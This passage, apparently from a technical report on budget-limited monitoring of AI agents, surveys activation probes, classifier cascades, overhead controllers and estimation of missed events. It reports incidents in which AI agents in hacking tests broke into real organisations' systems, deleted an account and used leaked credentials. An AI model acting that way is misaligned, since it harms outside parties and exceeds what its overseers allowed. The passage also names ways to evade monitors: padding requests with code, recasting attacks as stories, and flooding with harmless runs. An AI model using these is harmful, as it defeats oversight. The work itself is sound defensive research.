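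The probe that replaced it uses activations from every layer of the model it monitors. Each training label applied to a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin innocently, so the researchers gave the most weight in training to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. They also averaged its score over 16 tokens so that one odd word couldn't trigger it. With its threshold set to refuse 0.1 percent of ordinary chats, a version of the probe used alone let about 1.4 percent of attacks succeed in a test on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks.

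During a month-long trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5 percent of exchanges. For those, the system combined the scores of the probe and a separate classifier, giving them nearly equal weight. It would have refused only 0.05 percent of all traffic, or about 1 in 100 of the escalated exchanges. Combining the scores helped because the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes.

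The savings in compute are much clearer than the gain in robustness. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts against the probe cascade and five in 569,000 against the cascade of two classifiers. They found too few vulnerabilities to show that the probe cascade is harder to break. If the separate classifiers increased compute by roughly the 23.7 percent that Sharma and colleagues measured, the probe cascade would increase it by less than 1 percent.

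### Google's probes for Gemini

A probe can work well on most prompts and still miss nearly every attack of a particular kind. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes at Google DeepMind meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on harmful requests hidden in very long prompts full of code.

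| Classifier | Harmless coding prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| Probe chosen for further tests | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

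The first probe in the table fails because it averages over all the tokens. A harmful request of a hundred tokens barely changes the average over several hundred thousand. If this probe were the first stage of a cascade, an attacker could keep a harmful request from reaching the second stage by pasting in enough code. Using the highest moving average fixes this, but a very long harmless prompt has many chances to contain one passage that looks suspicious, so false positives rise to 13.6 percent.

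The chosen probe learns how much weight to give each token, and its score is the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens. Kramár and colleagues also trained a probe directly on long prompts, which had similar overall error but took 22 times as much compute to train.

Kramár and colleagues built a cascade with two thresholds. It accepts the probe's classification when the score is very low or very high, and sends the cases in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade sent about 8 percent of prompts to Flash and had a lower weighted error than either classifier alone. They report that a cascade can outperform Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide. Neither classifier handled determined attackers well. When another model rewrote the attacks as stories, the chosen probe missed 42 percent of them and Flash missed 21 percent.

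All three studies tested chats, not agents. Sharma and colleagues used a chatbot with preset questions, Cunningham and colleagues classified exchanges between a user and an assistant, and Kramár and colleagues classified only the input. The compute figures should also apply to agents, since a probe does the same arithmetic on any token. The error rates may not apply, because much of an agent's trajectory is tool output, and whether deleting a database is harmful can depend on what the user authorised 200 steps earlier.

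Researchers have started to test probes on agents. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) trains them on long records of agents doing cybersecurity work, but does not cover models that deliberately try to evade monitoring. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) examines whether activations improve predictions about agents over those a capable monitor can make from the visible history alone. A company with a good text monitor should run that comparison on its own agents before relying on a probe.

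### Searching 481 million stored transcripts

Anthropic used a cascade to search its own records in July 2026. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began looking for similar cases on July 23. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and had identified three incidents by July 24.

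It later found a fourth. All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner, and the instructions wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access.

- In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to give up, but the command to end the exercise didn't work. It then broke into an outside organisation's machine and read one person's personal information.
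- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had nearly the same name as its fictional target. It did this in four separate runs, and in one of them it downloaded user data and deleted an account.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. The repository removed it in less than an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. One of them leaked credentials, and Claude used these to enter a security company's database.
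- An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule. It scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's systems, then stopped when it recognised the company as real.

The first search left out the January transcripts. Anthropic came across them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Choosing which transcripts to search was in effect the first stage of the cascade, and the later stages could not read any transcript it excluded.

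The second search, of about 481 million transcripts, also covered training runs, tests unrelated to hacking, and logs of agents working for other agents. Its first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and passed 9.2 million, or 1.9 percent, to Claude. Claude found no other incidents as serious as the four already known. At the running example's price of $0.10 per reading, 9.2 million readings would cost $920,000, compared with $48 million for all 481 million. Anthropic's actual costs may have been very different.

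The first scan suited this search well. An agent can't attack an outside system without contacting it, so most such attacks should leave an address in the transcript. The same scan could easily miss an agent that deleted its own company's data.

A random sample of the other 472 million transcripts would reveal little about harm this rare. Even if Claude read a million of them with perfect recall and found no incidents, there could still be about 1,400 in the rest. A second scan for a different sign, such as the use of stolen passwords, would probably be a better use of the money.

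Anthropic could do all this because it had kept the transcripts. The first two affected organisations it reached hadn't noticed the intrusions themselves. Until then, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts after the fact. If every transcript is stored, someone with a new question or a better monitor can still read a run months later, even if nobody sampled it at the time.

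Storage costs very little compared with monitoring. In the running example, a month's text takes up roughly 200 gigabytes and would cost about $4 a month to store, assuming 2 cents per gigabyte. Suppose that after six months the organisation discovers a kind of fraud that the small monitor always scores too low. If a simple rule can narrow the six million stored trajectories to 2 percent, the strong monitor can read those 120,000 for $6,000 at the half-price batch rate.

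The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that almost no other developer could run a search on this scale. That is probably true, but most organisations have far fewer transcripts to search. They may find searching easier than keeping complete records from every place where their agents run, including tests run by partners. These records also contain passwords and customer data, so organisations have to protect them and decide when to delete them.

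Stored records also help only when somebody reads them, and the January intrusion went undiscovered for about seven months.

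## Keeping monitoring within its limit as load changes

The plans so far assume that a million trajectories a month arrive at a steady rate of about 1,400 an hour. Real traffic rises during working hours and jumps when a scheduled job starts thousands of agents at once. With a fixed sampling rate, the compute used for monitoring rises and falls with traffic. A monitor that reads 20 percent of trajectories reads 280 in a normal hour and 560 when the load doubles, and longer trajectories take more compute to read.

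Ordinary programs can be far less steady. In a file-compression program that Huang and colleagues monitored, some variables changed once or twice during a run and one changed 2.5 billion times. Picking a sampling rate in advance that kept the monitoring overhead predictable would be very hard, so they fixed the overhead and let the amount of checking vary.

### A controller for overhead

In Software Monitoring with Controllable Overhead (SMCO), a feedback controller keeps measuring the monitoring overhead and switches monitoring off while the overhead is above the user's target. Huang and colleagues developed SMCO from an idea that Callanan and colleagues introduced in 2008.

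If a program takes time R by itself and monitoring adds time M, the overhead is M / R. The controller uses monitoring's share of the total time, M / (R + M). A target overhead of 10 percent corresponds to a target share of 0.1 / 1.1, or 9.1 percent.

The simpler of the two SMCO designs has a single controller for the whole program. The program contains two copies of each function, one that reports every change to a variable and one that reports nothing. At each function call, the controller calculates the error:

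e = p / (τ + p) − m_t

Here p is the time monitoring has taken so far, τ is the time the program has spent on its own work, and m_t is the target share. If e is above zero, the program runs the copy that reports nothing. Otherwise, it runs the copy that reports.

For example, suppose the program has worked for 100 seconds and monitoring has taken 12. Monitoring's share is 12 / 112, or 10.7 percent, so the controller turns monitoring off. It turns monitoring on again after the program has worked for another 20 seconds, because 12 seconds is 10 percent of 120.

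This is related to the PID controller, which can react to the current error (proportional), the sum of past errors (integral) and how fast the error is changing (derivative). The single controller is integral because it compares totals for the whole run, so a quiet period leaves room for heavier monitoring later, and the target limits only the average overhead. Neither SMCO design uses the derivative part.

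### Giving each source its own share

The single controller tends to be off during bursts, so it misses anything else that happens then. In one test with a 10 percent target, three variables changed between 10 and 100 times, all during heavy activity. The controller recorded at most one change to each.

The two-level design gives every source of events, such as a function or a block of memory, its own lower controller. After each event, the lower controller switches its source off for a time d:

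d = p / m_l − (τ + p)

In this formula, p is the time taken to process the event, τ is how long the source had been on before the event arrived, and m_l is the source's target share. If an event takes 2 microseconds to process and the target share is 1 percent, each on-off cycle has to last 200 microseconds. If the event arrives after 50 microseconds, the controller switches the source off for 148 microseconds. If it arrives after 300 microseconds, the formula gives a negative number, so the source stays on.

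An upper controller adjusts the shares every T seconds. Its error is the overall target share minus the share that all the sources together used in that interval. It adds this error to a running sum E and gives each of the n sources a new target:

m_l = m_t / n + K × E

The constant K, known as the gain, controls how strongly the shares respond to E. If many sources are quiet, part of the overall target goes unused, so E grows and every source's share goes up, though only the busy sources use the increase.

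Huang and colleagues call their strategy optimal because it monitors as many events as possible within the target overhead. Average overhead should fall below the target only because the controller was already monitoring everything during quiet periods. This standard gives every event the same value, so meeting it doesn't mean that SMCO finds the most bugs.

In tests with the same 10 percent target, the single controller monitored many more events than the two-level design, which used some of the allowed time for extra calculations. The single controller was more accurate for variables that changed more than a million times, and the two-level design was more accurate for those that changed fewer than 100 times. The two-level design seems the better model for monitoring agents, because one rare action can do the damage.

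### How well the controllers kept to the target

In the file-compression program, the single controller's observed overhead followed the target from 10 to 140 percent. The two-level design's overhead followed the target from 10 to 100 percent, then levelled off as it approached the 120 percent that full monitoring required. At a target of zero, the program still ran 4 percent slower because of the controller and the unused reporting code.

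A text-search program behaved differently because it spent most of its time waiting for the disk. Its overhead never exceeded 9 percent, however high the target, and at that level the two designs monitored 99.7 and 99.5 percent of events. In a third test, Huang and colleagues used the two-level design to look for memory that a program had stopped using. As the target rose, monitored events increased from 300,000 to over 4 million. The largest deviation from a target that they mention was an overhead of 22.7 percent when the target was 20 percent.

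Raising the target works only while the machine has spare processor time. In the 2008 tests by Callanan and colleagues, a web server's observed overhead rose with the target up to about 60 percent, when the processor was fully used. Beyond that point, more monitoring could only slow the service.

The controllers also needed tuning. With a target of 20 percent, adjustments every 0.4 seconds and a gain of 0.1, the upper controller took about 50 seconds to settle. Larger gains made the shares swing so widely that the controller sometimes had to turn monitoring almost off to make up for earlier excesses. With adjustments every 10 seconds, it did not reach the target before the test ended.

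Adjusting quickly can also make the overhead unstable. An earlier version of the upper controller multiplied the shares by a correction factor instead of adding a correction to them. When it adjusted them every 0.4 seconds, it raised every share sharply after the first interval because only a few variables had been active. Many more then became active, and the overhead kept swinging for the rest of the run. This version did better with a 10-second interval because its first adjustment was based on more of the program's behaviour.

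Another problem was that the clock updated only ten times a second. Most checks finished between two ticks and appeared to take no time, so the controller let monitoring exceed its limit. Updating the clock 100 times a second fixed this.

Even a well-tuned controller leaves gaps in monitoring. In *Methods for Reducing Monitoring Overhead in Runtime Verification*, Wu (2013) considers SMCO unsuitable where a monitor must detect every violation, because SMCO ignores events whenever it is over the limit. Later researchers combined SMCO with estimates of what happened in the gaps, a method called Adaptive Runtime Verification.

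### Waking the monitor at fixed intervals

A monitor that wakes at fixed intervals interrupts the program equally often in busy and quiet periods. *Time-triggered Runtime Verification* (Bonakdarpour, Navabpour and Fischmeister) developed such monitors for systems with strict deadlines, where a burst of checks could make the program miss one.

The difficulty is choosing an interval between wake-ups that misses no changes. If a variable changes twice within one interval, the monitor sees only the last value, so the longest safe interval is the shortest possible time between two relevant changes. To find it, the researchers draw a graph of every path through the program and label each step with the shortest time it can take.

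In a small example from Wu, a program changes b, then changes c one time unit later, then changes d two units after that. The longest safe interval between the monitor's wake-ups is 1 unit. But if the program also saves the change to c in a buffer, the monitor can read it at the next wake-up and only has to separate the changes to b and d, so the interval can increase to 3. Finding the fewest changes to buffer is hard (NP-complete), but Wu found that approximate solutions hardly affected memory use or running time.

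Without a buffer, the safe interval can be so short that most wake-ups are wasted. In one test program, the monitor woke more than 209,000 times when nothing relevant had changed, and the program took 1.33 times as long as with a monitor that responded to each event. When Bonakdarpour and colleagues used buffers to make the interval 50 times as long, none of their test programs had wasted wake-ups. Three programs then ran faster than with the event-based monitor, but some others were still slower.

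Buffering can bring back some of the unevenness that fixed intervals were meant to remove, because the monitor has more to read after a busy period. In one program, the time per wake-up varied more than with the event-based monitor. Wu also tested a hybrid that switches between the two methods, and it usually did at least as well as the better of them.

### Following a few objects completely

Dropping events to save time can make the remaining events misleading. If a rule requires a program to close every file it opens, a monitor that samples events at random may record the opening and miss the closing. It will then report a violation that never happened.

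*QVM* (Arnold, Vechev and Yahav, 2008) avoids this by sampling objects instead of events. The system runs Java programs, and when a program creates an object, such as a file or an image, it decides whether to track it. It marks the chosen objects and records every relevant event involving them. The user sets an overhead budget, and the researchers suggest 5 to 10 percent in a live system and up to 100 percent in testing.

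QVM keeps a separate sampling rate for each place in the code that creates objects. When the overhead is too high, it lowers the rate at the places that use the most time and still tracks every object from rarely used ones. With a 5 percent budget, nearly every such place in the test programs had at least one tracked object. When the researchers used the same rate everywhere, a significant share of places had no tracked objects in at least half of the programs.

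The share of objects that QVM could follow varied greatly between programs:

| Program | 1% budget | 5% budget | 10% budget | 20% budget | 100% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| javac | 0.4% | 4% | 9% | 31% | 49% |
| eclipse | 4% | 12% | 28% | 44% | 67% |
| luindex | 5% | 79% | 97% | 99% | 100% |

Monitoring every object in javac would have added about 970 percent to its running time, but nearly half of them could be monitored within a limit of 100 percent added time. This is possible when a few objects account for much of the added time.

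QVM can exceed its overhead budget if one of the few objects it follows is busy and long-lived. It then performs an emergency shutdown, in which it stops following its current objects and may have to discard their incomplete histories, so it can lose the longest and busiest histories first. An agent monitor that did the same would probably drop runs as long as those in Anthropic's four incidents.

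### Dividing the work among many users

A company with many users can have each user's copy of a program check something different. Bodden and colleagues divided the monitored points in a program into small sets, each able to detect some violation on its own, and gave each user one set. One program needed 742 sets to check that it never changed a collection while stepping through it. Monitoring all the sets at once added 25 percent to the running time, but only 56 of the sets added more than 5 percent individually.

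The method helped less when one set contained a very busy point, because whoever received that set still had most of the overhead. So the researchers also tried switching monitoring on and off. This reduced the overhead in every test, but it could miss any violation that began while monitoring was off.

The system is designed to miss some violations but raise no false alarms. For example, one rule requires a program to check whether a list has another item before fetching one, so two fetches in a row are a violation. If the monitor ignores a check made between two fetches, it raises a false alarm. The system therefore stops monitoring only the events that could start or complete a violation. It keeps watching for events that would rule out a suspected violation until no suspected violations remain.

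The same applies to a rule that an agent must get approval before deleting anything. A monitor that was off when a manager gave approval would flag a legitimate deletion. Recording an approval takes almost no compute, so a system should keep recording approvals even when it cuts back on everything else.

### What carries over to agents

The researchers tested these designs on ordinary programs, so applying them to AI agents is an inference. Feedback on spending should carry over well. Each day, an organisation can set its sampling rate from what is left of the month's budget:

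sampling rate = money left / (runs expected × cost per reading)

If a busy spell has used $15,000 of the running example's $20,000 by day 20, and 333,000 runs remain, the new rate is 15 percent. Recalculating the rate daily keeps the budget from running out before the end of the month. Lowering the rate also keeps some monitoring in place, whereas switching it off, as SMCO does, would create periods when misuse could go undetected.

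The system should store each run's sampling rate, because the Horvitz–Thompson weights depend on it. It should also count tokens as it uses them. If it waits for a provider's daily usage report, it may exceed its budget for the same reason SMCO did with the slow clock.

Following the two-level design, an operator could set a separate rate for each type of agent. Suppose 90 rarely used types produce 50,000 of the million monthly runs and a few popular types produce the rest. Checking every run of the rare types would leave 150,000 readings for the other 950,000 runs, so the rate for the popular types would fall only from 20 to about 16 percent.

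The comparison does not hold for skipped events. SMCO can skip events with little loss of accuracy because neighbouring events are often alike. Two successive values of a loop counter, for example, are close together, so missing one hardly changes the recorded range. Accuracy was typically 90 percent or better at a 10 percent target. But an agent's successive tool calls may have nothing in common, and the monitor may skip the one that emails the stolen data.

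SMCO also works at a smaller scale. It makes a decision at every function call, so small errors average out quickly. A reading by the strong monitor takes seconds and 50,000 tokens, and reading a single run of 2 million tokens would use as many tokens as 40 ordinary readings. A few such runs could push an hour's token use off target. But the organisation can count the tokens in a finished run before deciding whether to read it.

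An agent monitor doesn't need a longest safe interval between wake-ups if the agent's log is complete, because the log preserves every event in order. Waking the monitor less often delays its verdicts but doesn't lose evidence. A fixed interval limits the number of calls to the monitor, but not the compute each call uses. In the tests by Bonakdarpour and colleagues, most of the time per wake-up went to interrupting and resuming the program, whereas a call to a language model uses more compute after a busy period because the model has more to read.

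Splitting the checks among many copies is least useful for monitoring agents, because once a language model has read a trajectory, asking it about five kinds of harm takes little more compute than asking about one. Splitting also relies on the same violation occurring in many copies. If only one of 742 sets of checks could detect a violation, the violation would have to occur in about 2,200 randomly assigned copies for a 95 percent chance of detection.

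### When load doubles for an hour

If the only limit is the monthly budget, an hour of doubled load needs no response, because the extra 280 readings cost only $28 out of $20,000. The decision becomes difficult when the limit is on capacity, such as a provider's cap on requests or what the organisation's own hardware can handle.

Suppose the strong monitor in the running example can make only 280 readings an hour, all of which it needs at normal load. In the busy hour, 2,800 runs arrive instead of 1,400. The organisation has four main options:

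| Response | Runs read | Chance of flagging a given harmful run | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the sampling rate | 10% | 0.08 | None |
| Queue the extra readings | 20% | 0.16 | Verdicts up to an hour late |
| Use the small monitor for some readings | 20% | 0.13 | None |
| Slow the agents | 20% | 0.16 | Runs start up to an hour late |

These figures are calculations from the example, not measurements.

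Halving the sampling rate is the simplest option and keeps verdicts prompt, but it lets an attacker hide one harmful run by starting thousands of harmless ones. At ten times the normal load, the sampling rate would be 2 percent, and the harmful run would have a 1.6 percent chance of being flagged.

Queueing keeps coverage at 20 percent because the monitor can read the logs later. But if the monitor has no spare capacity, the backlog of 280 readings remains until traffic falls below normal. With 10 percent spare capacity, the monitor would finish the hour 252 readings behind and take nine more hours to catch up. No verdict would be more than about 50 minutes late. That delay is probably acceptable for checks made after a run ends, so queueing is a good default for them if the monitor has spare capacity. If the agents have to wait for each verdict, queueing slows them down.

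Switching to a smaller monitor works if both monitors share the same hardware or budget. With the budget for 280 strong readings, the organisation can run 249 strong readings and 311 small ones, enough for the full 20 percent sample. The 0.13 in the table assumes that the small monitor alone has a recall of 0.5. In this example, the mixture beats halving the rate if the small monitor's recall is above 0.08, although a high false positive rate could still make the mixture a bad choice for reviewers.

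In the combined plan's cascade, the small monitor reads every run, which normally costs half of the $28 that the organisation spends each hour. When the load doubles, this costs the full $28, and no money is left for the strong monitor. The best response may be to have the small monitor still score every run and to queue the most suspicious tenth for the strong monitor.

Slowing the agents preserves coverage and keeps verdicts prompt, but users have to wait. An average can hide how unevenly the delay is distributed. Arnold and colleagues give the example of a program with two parallel threads and a monitoring budget of 10 percent. If all the monitoring happens in one thread, the program takes 20 percent longer to finish.

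When load rises, an organisation can keep reading every higher-risk run and reduce coverage only for lower-risk runs. If 5 percent of runs have access to production systems, 140 such runs arrive in the busy hour. The strong monitor can read all 140 and use its other 140 readings on the remaining 2,660 runs, covering about 5 percent of them. In a normal hour, the same policy would cover about 16 percent of the lower-risk runs.

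If one customer causes the burst, the organisation can slow that customer's agents and leave everyone else's sampling rate unchanged. Flooding the system with harmless runs then no longer helps a customer hide a harmful one, because the extra runs wait in that customer's own queue instead of lowering the chance that the monitor reads the harmful run.

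## Reaching a verdict when events were missed

A monitor that skips events to save compute still has to reach a verdict on the run. The rule about secrets forbids an external send after the agent has read a secret, so a send that follows a gap may or may not be a violation, because the agent may have read a secret during the gap.

The simplest way to handle missed events is to keep a list of every state the rule's machine could be in. This rule has three states: no secret read, secret read, and rule broken. If the list held only "no secret read" before the gap, it holds the first two states after one missed event and all three after two. The monitor raises an alarm only when "rule broken" is the only state left on the list. It therefore never raises a false alarm, but after two missed events it can confirm a violation only if it observes a new read and a later send.

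Skipping events at random is especially bad for rules that link two events. If a violation consists of one read and one send, a monitor that checks a random fifth of all events checks both with probability 0.04. If it checked every event in a random fifth of the runs, the probability would be 0.2.

### Rules that tolerate missing events

Some verdicts are safe even when the record is incomplete. Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister (2021), in *What can we monitor over unreliable channels?*, call a verdict trustworthy if a monitor that reaches it on a damaged record would also have reached it on the original. They consider four kinds of damage:

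| Damage to the record | Which verdicts are trustworthy | The rule about secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Lost events | "False" if extra events could never repair a violation, "true" if they could never spoil a success | Only "false" |
| Repeated events | All, unless repeating an event can change whether the run obeys the rule | All |
| Events out of order | All, if the rule depends only on whether certain events occur | None |
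| Altered events | None, for any rule that a monitor can decide | None |

If the monitor records a read followed by a send, the violation is real even if the monitor missed other events. An inconclusive verdict means little, because the missed events may include the violation. For the rule about approving deletions, a "false" verdict can't be trusted, because the monitor may have missed the approval.

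Kauffman and colleagues prove that a verdict that is trustworthy when one event may be lost is also trustworthy when any number may be lost. They also show that no rule a monitor can decide keeps all its verdicts trustworthy under loss, though many rules keep at least one. In a survey they cite, 37.2 percent of the specifications covering a whole run only required something to happen always, never, or some number of times. All of these have a trustworthy verdict under loss.

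For some agents, misordered events may be a bigger problem than missing ones. An agent that calls several tools at once, or works on several machines, can produce a log with events in the wrong order. If the agent sent a report and then opened a password file, swapping the two entries would make it appear to have sent the report after opening the file, a violation that never happened.

The analysis by Kauffman and colleagues assumes that the monitor has no information about where events are missing. *Runtime Verification of LTL on Lossy Traces* (Joshi, Tchamgoue and Fischmeister, 2017) studies temporary losses, after which the monitor receives events again. For some rules, the monitor can then recover completely. Suppose an agent must run the tests at some point after changing a configuration file. After a gap, the monitor can't determine whether a test run is due. The next test run settles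 any outstanding obligation, and the next change creates one, so either event resolves the uncertainty.

Joshi and colleagues' algorithm looks for groups of states like these, where the same event leads to the same next state. If it finds a suitable group, it builds a monitor that outputs "unknown" during the gap and resumes when a suitable event arrives. Recovering the lost events later can't overturn the resumed verdicts. Of 97 common specification patterns, 42 passed the test. On one video player, the monitor reached the same final verdict as a monitor with the complete record, even at the lowest monitoring budget, where it missed about 96 percent of events.

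The result was less complete on records of 16,467 computing tasks from a Google cluster, all of which had missing or incomplete events. For four of the five rules tested, about a third of the tasks never produced the event that the monitor needed in order to recover.

The rule about secrets fails this test because a violation is permanent and may have happened during the gap. A designer can limit the damage by applying the rule separately to each session, provided the agent carries nothing over between sessions.

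### Estimating what happened in the gap

After two missed events, the rule about secrets could be in any of its states, so it would help to know how likely each one is. *Runtime Verification with State Estimation* (Stoller, Bartocci and colleagues, 2011) calculates this by combining a statistical model of the system with the rule's state machine.

The statistical model is a hidden Markov model. It assumes that the system is always in one of a few states that the observer can't see. Each state produces events with certain probabilities. After each event, the system moves to another state or stays where it is, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. For an agent, the hidden states might correspond roughly to planning, editing and reporting. Once someone has chosen the number of states, a standard learning algorithm can estimate these probabilities from complete records.

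The machine for the rule is a deterministic automaton, so its current state and the next event determine its next state. In the method, the monitor keeps a weight α(i, m) for every combination of a hidden state i and an automaton state m. This weight is the probability of getting the observations so far and ending in that combination. When the monitor sees an event v, it updates the weights as follows:

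new α(j, n) = b_j(v) × sum of α(i, m) × A_ij

A_ij is the probability that the system moves from hidden state i to hidden state j, and b_j(v) is the probability that state j produces event v. The sum covers every hidden state i and every automaton state m from which v leads to n. This is the forward algorithm, a standard method for hidden Markov models, extended to track the automaton's state as well.

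For an event that the monitor didn't see, the update has to allow for every event that could have occurred:

new α(j, n) = sum of α(i, m) × A_ij × p_j(m, n)

The new term p_j(m, n) is the probability that an event produced in hidden state j moves the automaton from m to n. The sum now covers every i and m. For a gap of ten events, the monitor applies this update ten times. If the length of the gap is unknown, the monitor does the calculation for each possible length and averages the results, weighted by the probability of each length.

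To get the probability of a violation, the monitor adds up the weights for the automaton states that break the rule and divides by the sum of all the weights.

### Ten unseen events

Suppose that each unseen event reads a secret with probability 0.02, sends data out with probability 0.05, and does neither with probability 0.93, independently of the other events. These figures are invented. With independent events, one hidden state is enough, and the update becomes three short formulas. If c is the probability that the agent has read no secret, s the probability that it has read one and sent nothing since, and v the probability that it has broken the rule:

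new c = 0.98 × c

new s = 0.02 × c + 0.95 × s

new v = v + 0.05 × s

An agent that starts with no secret has c = 1. After one unseen event, the probabilities are 0.98, 0.02 and 0. After two, they are 0.960, 0.039 and 0.001. After ten, they are 0.817, 0.146 and 0.037.

If the monitor then sees a send, every case in which the agent had read a secret becomes a violation, and the probability rises to 0.146 + 0.037, or about 0.18. The send doesn't make an earlier read more likely, because agents in this model send equally often whether or not they have read a secret. If the agent had read a secret before the gap, the probability of a violation by the end of the gap would be 1 − 0.95^10, or 0.40.

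The table gives the same figures for other gaps. The first four columns of probabilities are for an agent that had read no secret beforehand.

| Unseen events | No secret read | Secret read, nothing sent since | Rule broken | Rule broken, if the next event is a send | Rule broken, if the agent had read a secret before the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.904 | 0.087 | 0.009 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
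| 10 | 0.817 | 0.146 | 0.037 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.668 | 0.206 | 0.126 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| 40 | 0.446 | 0.211 | 0.343 | 0.55 | 0.87 |

Doubling the gap from 10 to 20 events more than triples the probability of a violation, because the agent has more time to read a secret and then send it. For the same reason, the monitor needs the actual length of the gap as well as the average. If a gap is equally likely to contain 0 or 20 events, the probability of a violation is 0.063, compared with 0.037 for a gap of exactly 10. Numbering an agent's tool calls would show the length of most gaps and add almost no overhead.

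The probability of a violation also depends on the order of the work. Suppose an agent reads files during the first five unseen events and sends messages during the last five. It reads a secret with probability 0.04 at each of the first five events and sends a message with probability 0.10 at each of the last five. The averages over the ten events are still 0.02 and 0.05, but the probability of a violation is 0.076, about twice as high as before. If the agent did all its sending first, the probability would be zero. A model with hidden states can capture phases like these, which the version with independent events ignores.

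### The Mars rover test

Stoller and colleagues tested the method on a simulation of a Mars rover receiving commands from Earth. The rule required every command to eventually succeed without failing first. They generated 200 records, each with 200 commands and an average of 587 events, and made about half of the records break the rule. About 30 percent of the commands in those records failed or never produced a result.

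They specified a model with six hidden states and learned its probabilities from half of the records. On the other half, they simulated an overhead controller that dropped 47 percent of the events. They then grouped these records by estimated probability of obeying the rule and compared the average estimate in each group with the share that obeyed it.

The average difference was 0.0205, or about two percentage points. Ignoring the gaps and applying the rule to the remaining events gave a difference of 0.3135, about 15 times as large.

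The result shows that the estimates were well calibrated, but not that they could pick out the bad runs. About half of the records obeyed the rule, so a method that assigned every record a probability of 0.5 would also have scored almost perfectly on calibration. The setup also made the task easier, because the monitor knew the length of every gap and the researchers used the complete records to work out which command each missing event belonged to, where a real monitor would have to guess.

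### Watching the run closest to a violation

In the example, the chance of a violation in ten unseen events is 0.40 if the agent has already read a secret and 0.037 if it hasn't, so monitoring is more useful in the first case. *Adaptive Runtime Verification* (Bartocci, Grosu and colleagues, 2012) uses this idea to divide a fixed overhead among many monitors, each following a different object in a program.

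They define a monitor's criticality as one divided by the expected number of events until a violation. To find that number, they combine the hidden Markov model with the automaton for the rule and solve the following equation for every state that doesn't already break the rule:

expected distance = 1 + average expected distance of the next state

The distance is zero once the rule is broken, and infinite if a violation might never happen. For the rule about secrets, an agent that has read a secret is on average 1 / 0.05 = 20 events from a violation. An agent that hasn't read one takes an average of 1 / 0.02 = 50 events to do so, so its distance is 70. When the agent's state is uncertain, the monitor averages the distances of the possible states, weighted by their probabilities. After the ten-event gap, the distance is 0.817 × 70 + 0.146 × 20, or about 60.

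The overhead controller then gives a larger share to monitors with higher criticality. If shares were proportional to criticality, an agent that had read a secret would get 3.5 times as much monitoring as one that hadn't.

That ratio is probably too low for agents. Over the next ten events, the first agent is almost 11 times as likely to break the rule, and a run of 40 actions will usually end long before an average wait of 70 events. A better measure would be the probability of a violation before the monitor's next check, multiplied by the severity of the harm, as when ranking groups by stakes.

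Bartocci and colleagues tested their system on Btrfs, a file system in the Linux kernel. The system checked that after a thread first took an object's lock, it held the lock whenever it used the object's protected data. It monitored a random share of function calls. In two of the three setups, it also used a processor feature to follow one object per thread through every operation, choosing the object at random or by criticality.

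In one set of runs, the researchers inserted an error and counted it as detected if the estimated probability of a violation was above 0.8 immediately afterwards. In another set, without errors, they counted how many monitors ended with an estimate above 0.8.

| Function calls monitored | Errors detected: no object followed | Random object | Most critical object | False alarms: no object followed | Random object | Most critical object |
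|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.0% | 57.4% | 50.1% | 30.3 | 11.7 | 12 |
| 75% | 31.2% | 69.3% | 79.4% | 47 | 36 | 17 |
| 85% | 34.1% | 72.3% | 85.1% | 5,502 | 5,606 | 5,449 |

Most of the improvement came from following an object completely, however it was chosen. At 75 percent sampling, following a randomly chosen object more than doubled detection, and choosing by criticality added another ten points and halved the false alarms. At 50 percent sampling, choosing by criticality detected fewer errors than choosing at random, perhaps because the estimates were too poor to guide the choice.

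The false alarms at 85 percent are a serious problem. A monitor that observes more events should make fewer mistakes, but this one made over a hundred times as many, and Bartocci and colleagues had not worked out why.

Most threads had only two objects to choose between, so a random choice was right about half the time. The quality of the ranking would matter more to an organisation choosing among thousands of agents.

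### Making the calculation faster

State estimation can use more compute than it saves. *Monitoring with uncertainty* reports that the calculations often use more than ten times as much compute as monitoring the events. If those calculations count towards the overhead limit, the controller has to drop more events, which creates more gaps to estimate.

For the Btrfs test, Bartocci and colleagues did the calculations in advance and stored the results as a network of up to 33,234 points. Each point holds one set of probabilities, and each new event or gap determines which point the monitor moves to. To keep the network finite, they merged sets of probabilities that differed by no more than 0.1 in total, which introduces errors that can accumulate. The method also requires an advance estimate of how long the gaps are likely to be.

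*Runtime Verification with Particle Filtering* (Kalajdzic, Bartocci and colleagues, 2013) offers a more flexible alternative. A particle filter replaces the exact probabilities with estimates from many simulated copies of the system, called particles. At each step, the monitor moves every particle to a random next state according to the model. If an event arrives, the monitor gives more weight to the particles that were likely to produce it, then draws a new set of particles from the old one in proportion to the weights. The share of particles in a state is the estimated probability of that state.

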